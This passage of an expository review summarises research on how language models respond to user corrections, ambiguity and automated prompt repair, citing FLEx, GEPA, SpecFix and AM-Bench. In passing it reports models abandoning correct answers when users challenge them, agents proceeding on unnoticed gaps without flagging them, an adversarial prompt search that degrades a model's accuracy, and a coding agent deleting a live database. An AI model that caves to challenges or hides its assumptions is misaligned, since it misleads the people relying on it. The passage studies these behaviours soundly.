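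A request to try again can also spoil a right answer. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the second attempt rescues, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The share of right answers afterwards is

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

A user who can already tell which answers are wrong will challenge only those, so $h$, the rate at which challenges make right answers wrong, doesn't matter. But a user who challenges every answer can easily end up with fewer right ones. If 90% of the first answers are right, challenging them all improves accuracy only if the rate at which wrong answers are corrected is more than nine times $h$. Experiments that give feedback only after a wrong answer can't detect this harm.

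In *Are You Sure?* (2023), challenging models about their answers lowered their performance, so the models must have changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Those models are old, and the size of the effect may be very different now.

Whether a model should accept a correction depends on what the correction is about. The user is the authority on what they meant, so the agent should normally accept "I meant separate pages". It should check a claim such as "that library can't produce separate pages", which may be false, as may a diagnosis of the error. Suppose the agent built the scrolling page because of a standing rule against making visitors click. If the developer tells the agent that it misread "pagination", the agent may well agree and apologize, but its agreement is no evidence for the diagnosis, and the rule would still apply to the next request.

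Newer models sometimes notice a misreading partway through a reasoning trace. Kariyappa and Suh's output check also let recent models repair drafts that broke a stated rule, but that is easier than finding an unspecified error. Neither result repeats the 2023 comparison with a current reasoning model, so they don't show how much it now helps to simply ask a model to check its answer.

### Turning explanations of errors into guidance

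Explanations helped even before models could converse well. In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) added explanations to the worked examples in a prompt. This improved large models' answers to new questions more than matched control texts did, so the extra length was not the reason. Small models didn't benefit. Unlike corrections, though, these explanations described why an answer was right rather than wrong.

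In *FLEx*, Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a model's own errors. One error was a misreading of a problem about 88 dogs in a park, of which 12 are running, "half of them" are playing with toys and a fourth are barking. The model took half and a fourth of the 12 running dogs, and concluded that 67 dogs were doing nothing. After a person wrote that the model had misread the problem and that "them" meant all 88 dogs, the model gave the expected answer, 10.

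The purpose of FLEx is to turn a few such explanations into guidance for questions that nobody has corrected yet:

1. Run the model on training questions and collect its errors.
2. Group similar errors, using the model's own activations for each question and wrong answer, and pick the most typical error from each group.
3. Have a person explain each error, add the explanation after the wrong answer, and revise it until the model answers correctly. If several attempts fail, move to another error in the group.
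4. Have GPT-4o mini write 50 different summaries of these explanations.
5. Choose one summary and add it to the standing instructions for all new questions.

To choose the summary, Avsian and colleagues calculated a score for each candidate $s$:

$$J(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \cos\big(\Delta_f(x_i),\, \Delta_s(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_f(x_i)$ is the change in the model's activations when it reads the explanation of error $i$, $\Delta_s(x_i)$ is the change when it reads the summary instead, and $w_i$ is the share of all errors that belong to that group. The selected summary shifts the activations in the direction most like that of the explanations.

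The researchers used 4 to 11 explanations for each of eleven Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, on three sets of questions. CounterBench contains questions about what would have happened in invented chains of cause and effect. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. ReasonIF tests whether a model follows an instruction about its reasoning, such as writing it in capitals. The table gives the average change in percentage points, compared with asking the model to reason step by step.

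| Method | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model criticizes and revises its answer | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Majority vote over five answers | +4.0 | +3.6 | +0.1 |
| A similar solved question in the prompt | +5.6 | +3.2 | +8.1 |
| FLEx | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| FLEx with correct solutions in place of explanations | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| FLEx with untested explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |

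In the best case, FLEx raised Qwen-32B's accuracy on ReasonIF from 78.3% to 96.3%, removing 83% of its errors. The average reduction in errors was much smaller, ranging from 16% on GSM8K to 34% on ReasonIF. On GSM8K, drawing five answers and taking a vote did better than FLEx.

The row with correct solutions is the most useful control because it shows that the right answers to past questions aren't enough. The last row is harder to interpret because its explanations differed from the successful ones in two ways. A model wrote them, and nobody tested them. Much of the harm also came from the two smallest Qwen models, one of which fell from 24.8% to 0.9% on GSM8K. Without those two, the untested explanations raised the CounterBench average by 1.5 points, compared with 7.3 for FLEx.

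An explanation that passes the test in step 3 isn't necessarily accurate. In one CounterBench example, the model reasoned that an event called Jext would still occur, then answered "no" when the right answer was "yes". The person explaining the error blamed an assumption about the causes and didn't mention that the answer contradicted the model's conclusion. The model then answered correctly, but any text that begins with "Your error is" reveals the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

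This weakness can't account for the gains on new questions, where nobody tells the model that it is wrong. But it is still unclear what the summary contributes. The CounterBench summaries read like rules for the task, for example that if either of two causes can produce an event, one of them is enough. A summary of another model's errors usually helped Qwen-7B too, by up to 6.7 points, compared with 8.1 for a summary of its own errors. The summaries may therefore work mainly by supplying missing information about the task. To test this, the researchers would have needed rules written by someone who had never seen the errors.

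### How students correct ChatGPT

People rarely separate the parts of a correction. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, covering December 2022 to January 2024. They describe three ways students tried to repair a failed exchange. Some overruled the method ("no, I don't want to ever use ifelse function in my code"), some flatly rejected the answer and then specified the task again, and some insisted on a particular answer ("i said its A, so say that").

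The messages closest to correcting a misreading begin with "no i meant" or similar words. One student told ChatGPT to keep the whole essay and cut about 300 words from it. In Ammari and colleagues' examples, students mostly state what they want and seldom say what ChatGPT misunderstood. An exception is a student working on a chemical engineering problem, who wrote "you forgot to include the density" and later supplied the right equation.

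Ammari and colleagues also counted phrases across the histories. "Rewrite" appeared in 56 messages, "that's wrong" in 7 and "try again" in 6, while "I apologize" appeared 415 times. An apology doesn't show that the next answer was right, and the study doesn't report a success rate for any kind of repair or establish who was right in each dispute. For example, one student concluded that ChatGPT was wrong because a friend had scored 84 out of 100.

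### Early misreadings that persist

When a user corrects a model in the same conversation, everything the model has already written can still influence its next answer. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user gives a request in pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready, then revealed at most one further fact in each message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting has to revise its answer later.

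Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the request was spread over several messages than when the model received it all at once. This was despite an advantage for the models in the multi-message condition, where the conversation ended as soon as any attempt was right. Two messages were enough to produce the effect. The reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

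Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models guessed at missing details, proposed complete solutions too early, and then relied on those solutions after new facts contradicted them.

This isn't quite a test of correction, because the simulated user never objected to a wrong assumption and only supplied the next fact, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. A model can take such a message as approval of what it has done so far. One guideline their system learned from failed conversations was to assume that users aren't satisfied with a solution until they approve it. A user who says outright that the assumption was wrong may therefore get a better result than the simulated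 user did, though Laban and Hayashi didn't try this.

Models released since the original study still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models. On a 0-to-100 scale, scores fell when the request came in pieces, by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest when given the whole request at once, but Luna lost the least when the request was split.

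### When to start again

Liu and colleagues divide the model's task into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the conversation, $I$ a possible intention and $R$ the reply. A correction should raise the probability of the right intention, $P(I \mid C)$. But the rest of the conversation can still affect the reply after the model has inferred that intention, an effect the formula leaves out. For example, an agent that has correctly inferred that the developer wants separate pages may still build them from the code for the scrolling page. Even a clear correction may therefore work less well in the old conversation than in a new one.

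Laban and Hayashi's results for two older models suggest that the old conversation does matter. The scores are averages over four kinds of task.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the facts as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fact per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One fact per message, repeating all earlier facts each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
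| One fact per message, then a restatement of all the facts | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In both the second and last rows, the model receives a message containing every fact, but in the last row that message follows the earlier conversation, and scores were 14 to 18 points lower. The restatement didn't tell the model to discard its earlier answers, so this is evidence against simply repeating the request in the same conversation, and weaker evidence against an explicit correction.

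Li and colleagues tested the effect of the model's earlier replies by replacing each one with "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 69% to 75%. In a subset of conversations, filler as long as the original replies worked equally well, so the shorter context didn't explain the improvement.

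Some of those rescues may be due to the second attempt alone. The researchers compared the new answers with the original ones, not with answers from an unchanged replay. When they repeated 60 of their strongest single-reply replacements twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

The benefit also depended on the task. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points when the model called software functions but lowered them by 13 points when it wrote code, perhaps because earlier code contains work worth keeping. In a further test on conversations that had gone badly, replacing a single reply improved the result 32% of the time, made it worse 11% of the time and made no difference in the rest. A reply's position was a poor predictor of whether removing it would help, so deleting the latest one won't reliably help.

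Starting again should therefore work best when the whole request fits in one message and the earlier replies contain little of value. If they contain something useful, the user can copy it into the new conversation. The user also has to change the request, because a model that has a strong bias toward one reading will probably repeat it. A developer using a coding agent should also undo the agent's changes to the files, or the new conversation will begin with the scrolling page already in place.

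### Making a correction last

A correction made in a conversation normally affects only that conversation. The developer who explains "pagination" today may have to explain it again next week, unless the software saves the correction or the developer adds it to the standing instructions.

A stored correction applies to requests that its author never considered. When Avsian and colleagues put the explanations into the instructions without summarizing them, Gemma-27B's score on ReasonIF fell from 75.0% to 45.7%. With the summary, it was 76.7%. A likely reason is that an explanation such as "all text must be capitalized" is right for one question and wrong for the next. The developer could make the same mistake by storing "never load items on scroll" when the rule should cover only one page. As a conversation grows, a model may also overlook a stored correction, just as it may overlook any other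 standing instruction.

Murty and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, limited this problem by giving each correction, or patch, a condition. For example, they told a review classifier that if someone describes a thing as "the bomb", it is good. The model used a patch only if it first judged that the patch applied to the text. Using one to seven patches raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on subsets of a review dataset.

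Developers can also train a correction into the model. Scheurer and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had a model revise its summaries using comments that people had written, selected the revisions that best reflected the comments, and trained the model on them. Afterwards the model could produce better summaries without seeing any comments. Because it learned from the revised summaries, an explanation helped only if it led to a better revision. A mistaken correction is also harder to remove after training, because the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version instead of deleting a line from the standing instructions.

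## Can an instruction be repaired round by round from written diagnoses?

A company that applies one standing instruction to thousands of inputs has an advantage over a person in a single conversation. It can try a new wording on many cases, count the errors, and return to the old wording if the new one does no better. Repeating this gives a loop:

1. Run the current instruction on a batch of cases and collect the wrong outputs.
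2. Write a diagnosis of what in the instruction may have led to them. A person or a model can do this.
3. Revise the instruction to address the diagnosis.
4. Run the old and new instructions on fresh cases, which played no part in writing the revision.
5. Keep the revision if it does better, discard it if it doesn't, and begin again.

Let $\hat{A}(p)$ be the share of fresh cases on which the model gives the right output under instruction $p$. If $p_t$ is the current instruction and $p'$ the revision, the last step is

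$$p_{t+1} = \begin{cases} p' & \text{if } \hat{A}(p') > \hat{A}(p_t) \\ p_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With few test cases, a useless revision can win by luck, so it is safer to require a margin larger than the sampling error. Choosing among many revisions also inflates the winner's score. Suppose ten revisions are each right 80% of the time and are scored on 20 cases each. The highest score will average about 93%, so the winner needs another test on cases not used to choose it.

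### Repairing an instruction by hand

In this invented example, the complaints manager at a furniture shop uses a model to summarize each complaint for a weekly meeting. The instruction is "Summarize the complaint in at most 60 words and leave out anything personal." One customer writes that a cot arrived three weeks late, after her baby was born, so she had to buy another. The summary mentions only a late delivery and a request for a refund. All 20 complaints in one batch give a reason, but 19 of the summaries leave it out.

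The manager asks the model why, and its answer cites the word limit. This is plausible, because a short summary has to omit something. The manager removes the limit and reruns the same complaints. Then the manager restores the limit and tries another idea, that the model takes "personal" to cover anything about a customer's private life.

| Instruction | Summaries that left out the reason |
|---|---|
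| Original | 19 of 20 |
| Word limit removed | 18 of 20 |
| Limit restored, "anything personal" replaced by "names, addresses and phone numbers" | 2 of 20 |

Running the original instruction twice could easily give 19 and then 18, so the limit wasn't the main cause. The drop to 2 is far too large to be chance. The manager had meant contact details, and the new wording makes that clear.

The new wording could also do harm, because the old instruction had at least kept customers' names out. The manager therefore runs the new one on 40 new complaints and finds no leaked names. If the true leak rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in 40 summaries is $(1-r)^{40}$. Setting this to 5% gives

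$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072$$

A clean result is therefore still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 7%. The two-sided intervals given earlier for flip rates use a stricter cut-off of 2.5%, which would raise this limit to about 9%. The calculation also assumes that all 40 complaints contain a name. If only 25 do, the limit rises to 11%. To get it below 1%, the manager would need about 300 complaints with names and no leaks. A program that searches each summary for the customer's name would be a better safeguard than the wording alone.

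Chen and colleagues, who developed the method for scoring each part of a prompt described earlier, call this kind of harm *prompt drift*. Let $\mathcal{S}_{t-1}$ be the cases that the model got right under the previous prompt and $\mathcal{F}_t$ those among them that it now gets wrong. Then

$$\text{drift}_t = \frac{|\mathcal{F}_t|}{|\mathcal{S}_{t-1}|}$$

Their program stops revising when the risk of drift exceeds 10%. Like a flip rate, drift needs a baseline from rerunning an unchanged prompt, because a model that gets each case right 90% of the time will show about 10% drift by chance.

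### How ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA run the loop

Researchers have automated all five steps. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi, in which a language model criticizes a prompt and then edits it. They call the criticism a "gradient", by analogy with the quantity used to adjust a model's weights during training. *TextGrad* (2024) extends the idea to systems with several components, such as one model that writes a search query and another that answers from the results. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changes the method for choosing which prompt to revise next.

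| Step | ProTeGi | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect failures | Runs the prompt on 64 examples and takes the errors in groups of four | Runs the system and evaluates its output | Runs a small batch and records the reasoning, tool calls, scores and any error messages |
| Write a diagnosis | Four criticisms of the prompt for each group | Feedback on the output, then on each earlier component that contributed to it | An account of which parts of the prompt led to success or failure |
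| Revise | One edit per criticism, plus two paraphrases of each edit | Rewrites the prompt from the feedback | Rewrites the prompt of one component |
| Test | Gives the more promising candidates more trials | Scores the candidates | Repeats the small batch, then uses a separate set of cases if the score improved |
| Keep | The best four | The best one | Prompts that do best on at least one case, unless another prompt does better overall on the same cases |

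Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and false statements. It improved on the starting prompt by an average of 15.3%. It beat a search that generated as many candidate prompts without using errors by only 3.9%. They reported the best test score among the final group of prompts, which inflates the gain over the single starting prompt.

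GEPA's rule for keeping prompts is meant to preserve a wording that handles one difficult case, even if its average score is mediocre. GEPA then randomly picks a prompt to revise, favouring those that score highest on more cases. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other methods on six tasks, including multi-step questions, instruction following, competition mathematics and delegating requests without revealing private information. The other methods included MIPROv2, which searches through combinations of instructions and worked examples, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights instead of the prompt.

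| Method | Average score, GPT-4.1 Mini | Average score, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.7 | 47.8 |
| TextGrad | 59.1 | not tested |
| GRPO | not tested | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 65.2 | 54.9 |

GEPA ran the Qwen system between 1,839 and 7,051 times per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GRPO still scored higher on one set of competition problems, 38% to 32%.

GPT-4.1 Mini gained the most, from 38% to 69%, on questions that require information from several documents. One starting prompt only instructed the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary of what it had already found. GEPA's version added that the query should look for documents the first search had missed, and should not merely paraphrase the question. GEPA had not been given this purpose, but could infer it because the same omission repeatedly caused failures.

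Much of GEPA's advantage comes from how it chooses which prompt to revise. On four tasks with Qwen, the full method raised the average score by 12.4 points. The gain was only 6.1 points when the researchers changed just this choice and always revised the best-scoring prompt. That simpler rule also lowered the instruction-following score from 36.9 to 30.4, so a prompt can score best during the search and still do worse than the original on the final test.

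Agrawal and colleagues also ran the loop in reverse, looking for prompts that stated the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics. The resulting prompt added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, because the model took the placeholder in the formatting instruction literally and ended most responses by copying it instead of giving a number. The researchers attribute this to the combination of trivia and a strict format, since the formatting instruction caused no such trouble in the clean prompt.

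### Does the written diagnosis add anything to trial and selection?

GEPA's comparison of selection rules can't show whether written diagnoses help, because the program wrote them under every rule. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of the loop separately, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles about who is lying.

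In the full version, the model described how its answers should change, then how the prompt should change to produce such answers, and finally wrote a new prompt. In the one-step version, it wrote a new prompt directly from the evaluated answers. Writing out the diagnosis gave significantly better results only on the logic puzzles, and only when the loop accepted every revision without testing it. On arithmetic, the one-step version may have done slightly better.

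The researchers then put false answers into the feedback, so the model diagnosed errors that it often hadn't made. This didn't significantly lower accuracy on any of the three tasks. Omitting the right answers lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles, but again only when the loop accepted every revision.

The model did benefit from seeing cases. Asking it to rephrase the prompt without any cases brought no significant gain. Asking it to improve the prompt without cases helped on science and arithmetic, but the full loop did better on arithmetic, and also on the puzzles when run without selection. Melcer and colleagues think that the loop mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit a length limit. Consistent with this, accuracy on the 30 training questions was not much higher after ten passes through them than after one. When the answers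 to those questions were consistently false, the model didn't learn the false answers.

The study could have missed a real benefit. With 30 runs of each unselected version, it had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. With five runs of each selected version, the chance was only 12%, and a careful company would include selection in its loop. The tasks also had clear instructions, so most errors were probably not misreadings. The content of a diagnosis may matter more when one phrase has caused the error, because a model won't learn from general advice that "personal" means contact details.

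In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, choosing among five revisions per round did significantly better than accepting each revision untested, but testing a single revision and rejecting it if it was worse did not. The benefit of testing therefore seems to have come mainly from having more attempts at a good prompt, at least on this task.

### Why a tested diagnosis need not be faithful

The rule for accepting a revision uses the old instruction, the new one and their scores, but not the diagnosis. If the test is sound, a revision that passes is an improvement, whatever the reason for proposing it. In the complaints example, the model's claim about the word limit was wrong, and testing it took 20 summaries.

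A false diagnosis can lead to a better score. In one of Melcer and colleagues' runs, Claude answered "unknown" to every part of a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, wrongly declared that all three characters were telling the truth, when one character's status was impossible to determine. The critic's error led to a diagnosis that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the revised prompt told the model never to accept "unknown" too early. Accuracy rose because "unknown" is rarely the right answer in this set and the model had been giving it too often. When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, the section with this false claim was the one that affected accuracy.

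Good diagnoses are still valuable because they save trials. Let $q$ be the share of diagnoses that lead to a working revision. If attempts are independent, it takes $1/q$ attempts on average to find a working revision. At 20 outputs per attempt, that averages 40 outputs if half the diagnoses work and 200 if a tenth do.

Poor diagnoses also make a passed test less convincing. Suppose working revisions always pass and useless ones pass by luck with probability $\alpha$. The probability that a revision that passed really works is

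$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,\alpha}$$

Suppose a test passes every revision that works and a fraction $\alpha$ = 5% of those that don't. If half the diagnoses lead to working revisions, a revision that passes has a 95% chance of working. If only one in twenty does, the chance falls to 51%. Revisions based on weak guesses therefore need a second test after they pass, as do clauses that look suspicious in an ablation.

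A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, either, which matters if people reuse the diagnosis elsewhere. A company might wrongly conclude from the puzzle result that every such puzzle has a definite answer, and write that into instructions for a task where "unknown" is often correct.

### When testing doesn't give enough protection

The argument depends on having enough tests. Testing on forty complaints can reveal that a new wording leaks a fifth of all names, but it will probably miss a leak that happens once in 500 summaries. Rare failures, such as a coding agent deleting a live database, often matter most. The developer can't responsibly repeat that failure on the real system to compare two wordings, so they need a copy of the system, and the agent may behave differently there.

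Cost can also limit testing. GEPA used most of its runs to validate prompts, not to produce diagnoses. A team that pays a doctor or lawyer to check each output may be able to afford only a few trials, which would give it more reason to care whether a diagnosis is right.

A test can also miss the same cases as the instruction if one person wrote both. The complaints manager listed names, addresses and phone numbers, then checked for leaked names. Neither the new instruction nor the check covers email addresses or account numbers. A model asked to check the summaries against the instruction would miss these too. Someone else should decide what counts as a leak, preferably by reading the original complaints before seeing the revised instruction.

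The logic puzzles have a similar problem. If "unknown" is rarely the right answer in the test set, a prompt that discourages it will score higher, even though it makes the model worse on the puzzles that really can't be solved. Melcer and colleagues also found weak evidence that errors in the test do more harm than errors in the diagnosis. False answers in the training cases caused no significant loss. Adding them to the validation cases lowered arithmetic accuracy in one exploratory comparison, but the drop was barely significant, and the other two tasks showed no such effect.

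### Repairing ambiguity from examples

A repair loop can sometimes find the intended reading without asking the user, if the specification contains other evidence of it. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpecFix, which rewrites descriptions of programming tasks that include example inputs and outputs.

One description asked for a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. The example showed the first meaning, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote followed the second. SpecFix added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input," and the model then consistently wrote correct programs.

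SpecFix works from what the model does with a description:

1. Have the model write 20 programs and group those that behave alike on test inputs.
2. Choose the largest group that satisfies all the examples. If no group does, take a program from the most common group and correct it until it does.
3. Show the model the chosen program and the rejected ones, and ask for the smallest change to the description that would allow only the chosen behaviour.
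4. Generate programs from the new description, and keep it if they vary less and fit the examples better. Repeat up to three times.

In the third step, the model diagnoses the source of the ambiguity in writing, but it does so while comparing programs that show how the two readings differ. Jia and colleagues also tried simply asking the model to judge whether a description was ambiguous and, if so, to resolve it. This lowered the share of correct programs in all six combinations of three models and two benchmarks, while SpecFix raised it in all six, by 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points.

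SpecFix improved GPT-4o's score on one benchmark by 6.8% relative to the original. The improvement was 4.2% when SpecFix tried only to fit the examples, and 0.9% when it tried only to make the programs vary less. Making a model settle on one reading evidently helps little without evidence, such as examples, that the reading is right.

The later version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), reports that SpecFix modified 43.58% of the descriptions and improved the success rate on those by 30.9%. Some of the modified descriptions may have been clear, because SpecFix intervenes when programs disagree or fail an example, and a model can write faulty programs even from a clear description. The share modified was 23.93% in the earlier version, so it depends considerably on the set-up. Repairs made for one model usually helped the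 others, but DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse on one benchmark with descriptions that the other models had repaired.

### Information that the user left out

No such evidence exists when the user omits a fact that appears nowhere else. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) measured how far prompt optimizers can compensate for such omissions in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*. They gave models incomplete versions of mathematical, medical and programming tasks and optimized the prompts with MIPROv2 and GEPA. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4.1 Mini got right.

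| Task | Incomplete request | After MIPROv2 | After GEPA | Complete request | Request written with a guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 24.8 | 45.5 | 42.6 | 94.1 | 89.1 |
| School mathematics | 1.1 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 96.4 | 90.6 |
| Medical questions | 87.7 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 98.6 | 90.4 |
| Programming | 33.9 | 37.8 | 34.1 | 77.0 | 87.6 |

The gaps between the incomplete and complete requests range from 10.9 to 95.3 points, and the optimizers closed only a small part of most gaps. If a school mathematics problem omits a number, no general instruction can restore it, because the number differs from problem to problem. In the earlier study, GEPA could infer the purpose of a search query because that purpose was the same for every question.

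Optimization also made the model less likely to point out that something was missing. GPT-4.1 Mini declined to answer 94.6% of the incomplete school mathematics problems before GEPA and 15.8% after, while accuracy stayed at about 1%. The score rewarded only correct answers, so nothing in the loop favored refusing, although that was usually the best response.

In the last column, Richter and colleagues had GEPA improve a guideline for writing requests rather than improve the instruction to the model. Under the programming guideline, for example, the writer should say whether a function may change its input and whether the order of the results matters. Developers can also give the guideline to the model to guide the questions it asks.

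These gains may be larger than real users would get. A language model played the user and had to extract the missing details from the correct answer. The researchers rejected requests that copied too much of the answer's text, but a paraphrase could still reveal part of it. On programming, the guided requests did better than the complete ones. Richter and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the original descriptions, though leaked hints could contribute. The guideline clearly mattered, because a writer with the same access to the answer but no guideline reached only 8.9% on school mathematics. The researchers didn't test whether people would follow such a guideline or supply accurate information.

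### When a vaguer prompt works better

More detail doesn't always help. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on programming tasks they had made less precise, either by removing a constraint or by replacing exact terms with vaguer ones.

Removing a constraint lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, whose problems have short descriptions, and by 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, whose competition problems also spell out formats, limits and examples. Using vaguer terms lowered it by 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench average was small because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Across the ten models, vaguer terms made 411 wrong programs correct and about 430 correct ones wrong.

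In one LiveCodeBench problem, a program has to find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The right method subtracts the longest path from twice the total length of the roads. One model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14, when the correct answer was 11. When the researchers deleted the line that limited the length of a road, the model used the right method. They suggest that this line, together with a note about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store), had triggered a familiar but wrong shortcut. They inferred this from the prompts and programs, and the deletion shows that the line affected the output but not why.

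Akli and colleagues count 47 problems on which less precise wording helped at least two models and hurt none, and conclude that the original wording had misled the models. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because spreading the same numbers of fixes and breakages across problems at random would have produced roughly 65 such problems. Each model also wrote only one program per version of each problem, so the study doesn't show how often an equally precise paraphrase would have had the same effect.

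A repair loop that tries deletions could find improvements like the one in the road problem. But it could also delete a constraint that the user needs, if none of the test cases depends on it. Before accepting a deletion, a developer should add cases in which ignoring the deleted line would produce a wrong result. If the line matters, the developer may be able to keep the requirement and change only the words that triggered the error.

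## Can the model catch a misreading before it acts?

The shop owner who asked for "customers who haven't ordered since March" found the misreading only after the model had returned the wrong list. The list is easy to redo, but if the model had emailed a discount code to everyone on it, the owner could not have recalled the emails. Before the model acts, the owner can have it restate the task, state its assumptions, or ask a *clarifying question* about what the owner wants.

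| Practice | Example | Error it exposes | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the task | "I'll list every customer with no order in March" | A misreading, if the new wording reveals it | Reading and approving the restatement before work starts |
| State an assumption and continue | "I've left out customers who have never ordered" | A gap that the model noticed but filled wrongly | Checking the assumption, and redoing or undoing the work if it was wrong |
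| Ask a question | "Should I include customers who have never ordered?" | A gap that the model noticed and left open | An interruption and a delay, which may turn out to be needless |

Only a restatement of the task can expose a misreading that the model hasn't detected. The model has no reason to ask a clarifying question in that case, but its restatement may still show the wrong reading. The restatement doesn't help if it just repeats the owner's phrase, "customers who haven't ordered since March". The owner can avoid this by asking about a specific case, such as whether the list will include someone who ordered in February and again in June. That customer belongs on the list under the model's reading but not under the owner's.

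### Do models notice that information is missing?

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. To learn what people leave out, they collected queries that three junior researchers had reworded after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query added information to the first, usually the scope of the question (such as a period or population), a technical term, or a preference about the answer.

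The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave them to three agents. A language model labeled each of the 1,922 responses "unaware" if the agent answered with no sign of having noticed a gap, "assuming" if it stated an assumption and went on, or "asking" if it asked the user a question instead of answering.

The most common response was "unaware" in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, question set and type of omission, accounting for up to 97.4% of responses. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification most often, but did so in only 12.6% to 18.1% of cases even when the question had lost every kind of detail. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, almost never asked.

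An agent that doesn't notice missing information can still guess correctly. When the researchers cut "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, DR Tulu's answer kept its perfect score. But when they cut "post-tonsillectomy" from a question about a drug for bleeding, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The omissions had no significant effect on how often the cited documents supported the agents' claims, so a user who checks the references will probably find them sound even if the report answers a different question.

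For three of the four types of omission, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than responses that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps an agent notices may be the more serious ones, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that stating assumptions is harmful. The score also covers only the first answer, whereas a stated assumption helps mainly when the user reads it and objects. In one question, the researchers replaced the name of a species with "a fungus". DR Tulu wrote that it took the question to be about two different biological systems, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user with a particular species in mind could see from that sentence what to add.

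### Finished tasks that break a rule

The result of a task tends to reveal an unclear or missing goal, but it may not reveal unclear or missing constraints. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these problems using 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or transcribing audio. Each task has seven versions. One is complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

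Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 20,160 runs in total. A run was complete if it did the required work, compliant if it broke none of the rules in the complete version, and successful if it was both.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
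|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

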